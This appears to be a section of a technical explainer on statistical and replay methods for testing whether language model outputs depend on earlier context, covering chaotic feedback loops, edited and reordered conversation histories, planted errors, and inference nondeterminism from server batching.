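The experiment also adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at one layer, a technique called steering. At one combination of steering and temperature, the most probable tokens repeated every seven steps for all 2,000 recorded steps, but the underlying state did not repeat. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small gap between two states doubled about every 7.6 steps.

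Anyone who tested only the text would find a cycle of seven tokens. At the last position in the cycle, the most probable token was always a double line break, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. Plotting each value against the one seven steps later gave a curve with a single hump, much like the logistic map. An IAAFT test on the series of these probabilities, with nonlinear prediction error as the statistic, should therefore reject its null hypothesis.

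Of 1,400 temperatures tested along one line, 182 produced chaos, and at 65 of those the text repeated exactly throughout.

Ordinary text generation differs from this loop in two main ways. First, it chooses one token at each step, which discards the small differences in probability that sustain the chaos. Second, its context grows, while the loop's input is always the same prompt plus a single vector. Some newer reasoning methods feed averaged tokens back into the model, but they also let the context grow.

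The experiment found no sign that chaos in the loop affects ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate at multiplication on prompts for which its loop was chaotic. After adjustment for problem difficulty, it was 0.15 points more accurate on those prompts, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

The Lyapunov exponent came from running a second copy of the loop from a state 0.000001 away and measuring how fast the two separated. This needs no surrogates, but the researcher must be able to restart the system.

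### Ways to replay a conversation

Replay means running the model again under the same or deliberately altered conditions. What it isolates depends on what the researcher changes:

| Procedure | What the researcher does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Sends each recorded prompt alone | The effect of the whole earlier conversation |
| Cut context | Keeps only the last few turns | How far back the dependence reaches |
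| Edited turn | Replaces one earlier answer and continues from there | The effect of that answer |
| Reordered history | Gives the model the same earlier records in a new order | The effect of their order |
| Repeated runs | Changes nothing | Ordinary variation at each turn |

Replay also makes a shuffle test easier to justify. A researcher can run an edited and an unedited conversation five times each, in random order. Under the null hypothesis that the edit has no effect, the ten outcomes are exchangeable. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten runs as edited, so if all the edited runs succeed and all the others fail, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The test doesn't require the conversation to be stationary.

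*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns an AI agent many times to find which step made it fail. Its simplest procedure repeatedly resamples one decision from the unchanged model and lets the agent continue from there. If the final outcomes vary widely, the outcome is sensitive to that decision. The researcher compares distributions of outcomes because a single new run could differ by chance.

### Comparing many runs at the same turn

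Researchers can also use repeated runs to test for memory when the refusal rate changes during a conversation. Suppose they run the same scripted user messages 100 times, and the model refuses at turn 5 in 20 runs and at turn 6 in 50. In 16 of the 20 runs where it refuses at turn 5, it also refuses at turn 6.

The analyst shuffles the turn-6 outcomes among the runs. Every shuffled copy still has 20 refusals at turn 5 and 50 at turn 6, so the difference between these counts cannot cause the test to reject the null hypothesis. If the two turns were unrelated, about 10 of the 20 runs that refused at turn 5 would also refuse at turn 6, and the probability of 16 or more doing so would be 0.0025.

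Because the prompts were identical, the link must come from something that differed between runs. If the service stayed the same, that was most likely the model's own earlier text. But the refusal at turn 5 may not have caused the later one, because an odd answer at turn 3 could have made both more likely. To isolate the effect of turn 5, the researcher has to edit that turn.

### Cutting the context

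In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later turns of real conversations between people and chatbots, using either the full conversation or a reduced version. GPT-5 judged the answers. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything, but deleting the whole history made answers much worse. A language model classified 36.4 per cent of the later user messages as needing no earlier context.

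A record of such a conversation could still have correlations over many turns, because users stay on a topic. The cut-context results suggest that much of this persistence does not require the model to remember distant turns, but they don't measure memory precisely, because an answer can change without getting worse. A researcher would estimate how far back the dependence reaches by comparing how often each type of answer occurs with different amounts of context. This is the replay version of the Markov-order tests, and it doesn't need every sequence of earlier words to recur in the record.

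Deleting text can cause its own problems, because the resulting conversation may be unlike any the model would normally process. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing steps for this reason and mainly replaces them with redrawn ones.

### Reordering inputs and reordering outputs

Shuffling recorded outputs only rearranges the model's responses to inputs in their original order. Re-running the model on reordered inputs lets it respond to the new order, which can produce behaviour that never occurred in the record.

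Suppose a model refuses two requests and then answers a third. Shuffling the record of refusals and answers can move the answer to first or second place, but it can't show what the model would have done if the second request had come first. Running the conversation again in that order can show this. If the model now answers that request, its earlier refusal depended on what came before.

The two methods can also correctly give opposite results. An agent might log the score of every action it takes and always choose the action with the best average so far. One new score hardly changes an average over many records, so the agent will tend to repeat the same choice for long periods. A shuffle test on its choices would reject the null hypothesis. But the order of the scores doesn't affect their average, so reordering the log would not change the agent's next decision.

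Xu and colleagues found this pattern of decisions in GPT-6 Astra. The model read 24 records of earlier choices and their scores, then chose one of four ways to select training data. Xu and colleagues either swapped the scores between choices or moved whole records to new positions.

Hosted models can give different answers to the same input, so they corrected for ordinary variation:

$$T=D_{12}-\frac{D_{11}+D_{22}}{2}$$

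D₁₂ is how often answers under the two conditions disagree, and D₁₁ and D₂₂ are how often two answers under the same condition disagree. If a model chooses A 70 per cent of the time under both conditions, all three rates average 42 per cent and T is zero.

Swapping the scores gave a corrected disagreement of 0.81, while moving whole records gave 0.00. Astra always chose the option with the best average, which explains why the order of the records had no effect. This result covers one kind of task with specially designed histories. In a separate experiment, moving records changed about 15 per cent of Qwen3-8B's choices; Qwen3-8B is a much smaller model.

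The software around a model can also make order matter. Xu and colleagues used a memory store that dropped its oldest records when full. Reordering the records changed which ones the store kept, and the corrected disagreement in Astra's decisions was 0.57. The disagreement was close to zero with a store that kept averages. A researcher who saw only the decisions might attribute this order dependence to the model.

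### Errors planted in the history

A model may make more mistakes late in a conversation because the context is long or because its earlier mistakes lead to new ones. A shuffle test can't separate these explanations. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated them in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by planting errors in the conversation history.

Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

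They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was equally long in every condition. An error-free history served as the control:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Turn 1 with turn 100 after an error-free history | The effect of a longer context |
| Turn 100 after an error-free history with turn 100 after planted errors | The effect of earlier errors |

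Long contexts and earlier errors both reduced accuracy. Larger models coped better with long contexts, and several with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But errors planted in the history still reduced their accuracy, and more errors reduced it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that the models continue the pattern in their context, as they learned to do when predicting text.

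This is stronger evidence of memory than an autocorrelation in the original record, because the researchers decided where the errors occurred. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns reduced the effect in models that answered directly. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the size of this effect in 2025 is a poor guide to its size in current models.

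*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested a less artificial change by having nine models play a controller, with either their own earlier messages or the real controller's in the context. With short prompts, results were similar either way. With one overloaded prompt, performance collapsed within ten turns when the context contained the models' own messages, but stayed level for all 36 turns when it contained the real controller's. In one case, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover, but handled it correctly when given the real controller's messages.

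A true history removes errors, but it also gives the model examples of how a controller talks. Some models copied the real controller's habit of volunteering wind and pressure readings, but made up the values. An error-free history in the model's own style, as in the running-total experiment, is therefore a cleaner control.

### Why an edited run needs an unedited one

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied conversations in which users revealed a task piece by piece. They replayed the users' messages to five models but replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027 across 2,973 conversations. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks.

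The replacement also shortened the context, so in a subset of 264 conversations Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original answer. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, which means that length in words does not explain the gain.

They next edited one answer at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 48.4 per cent of those with a pass/fail outcome, at least one edit turned failure into success.

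This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a rerun succeeds with no edit. Each conversation had about six edits, so it was rerun about six times. If reruns without an edit succeeded 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, 47 per cent of conversations would still have at least one success. Results varied even though the models ran at temperature 0. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of the edits three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

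A smaller control experiment gives better evidence. For 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues compared runs with an edited answer to new runs that kept the original. Editing raised the score by 0.085 on average (95 per cent interval 0.027 to 0.154), so earlier answers did affect later ones. Of the 219 edits, however, most (127) changed nothing, while 57 improved the result and 35 made it worse.

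*ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of methods for diagnosing failures in AI agents, builds this control into its measure. It restores the agent's environment to the moment before a chosen step and checks that every earlier observation is identical. It then runs the agent five times with a replacement action and five times with the original one. The effect of the replacement is the difference between the two success rates.

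Five runs per condition can detect only large effects. If the true success rate is 50 per cent in both conditions, the difference between the observed success rates has a standard error of 32 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference 80 per cent of the time would take about 390 runs per condition.

Even a well-controlled edit leaves out how the user would have reacted to it. If the researcher replaces a list of options with "Acknowledged", the user's recorded reply, "use the second option", no longer makes sense. The results describe how the model responds to the recorded messages, which may differ from what would have happened in a live conversation.

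### Hidden versions and server batching

A hosted model may change between the original conversation and the replay. Xu and colleagues list provider updates as a limitation of their experiments. The researcher should therefore use new unedited runs as the baseline instead of the old record, and send edited and unedited requests in random order so that drift affects both equally. If the provider has withdrawn the original version, the researcher cannot use a replay to find out how that version would have responded.

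Results can also vary when the version stays the same and the temperature is 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

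The differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the texts then diverge as they did in Jaca and colleagues' experiments. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0. When the software kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

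Batching could even create a daily rhythm. Suppose a model refuses a borderline prompt when the server processes it alone but answers it when the prompt shares a large batch. Because servers are busier by day, a researcher who sent this prompt every hour might record more refusals at night, although nobody had changed the model or its rules. There is no reason to expect other prompts to shift in the same direction, so using many different prompts should largely average out the effect.

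The effect of batching depends on the task. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* compared batches of 8 and 16 school maths problems. With greedy decoding, 2.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed. In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens, 10 to 22 per cent changed, but none of the 477 answers that finished within the length limits in both runs did.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of graphics processors can also alter greedy outputs. The effect was largest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change all the text generated after it.

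A researcher who runs an open model privately can fix the version, hardware and batch size, so replay isolates the effect of the context much more cleanly. But a private copy lacks the provider's routing, filters and changing load, so it can't show whether these caused a pattern in the hosted service.
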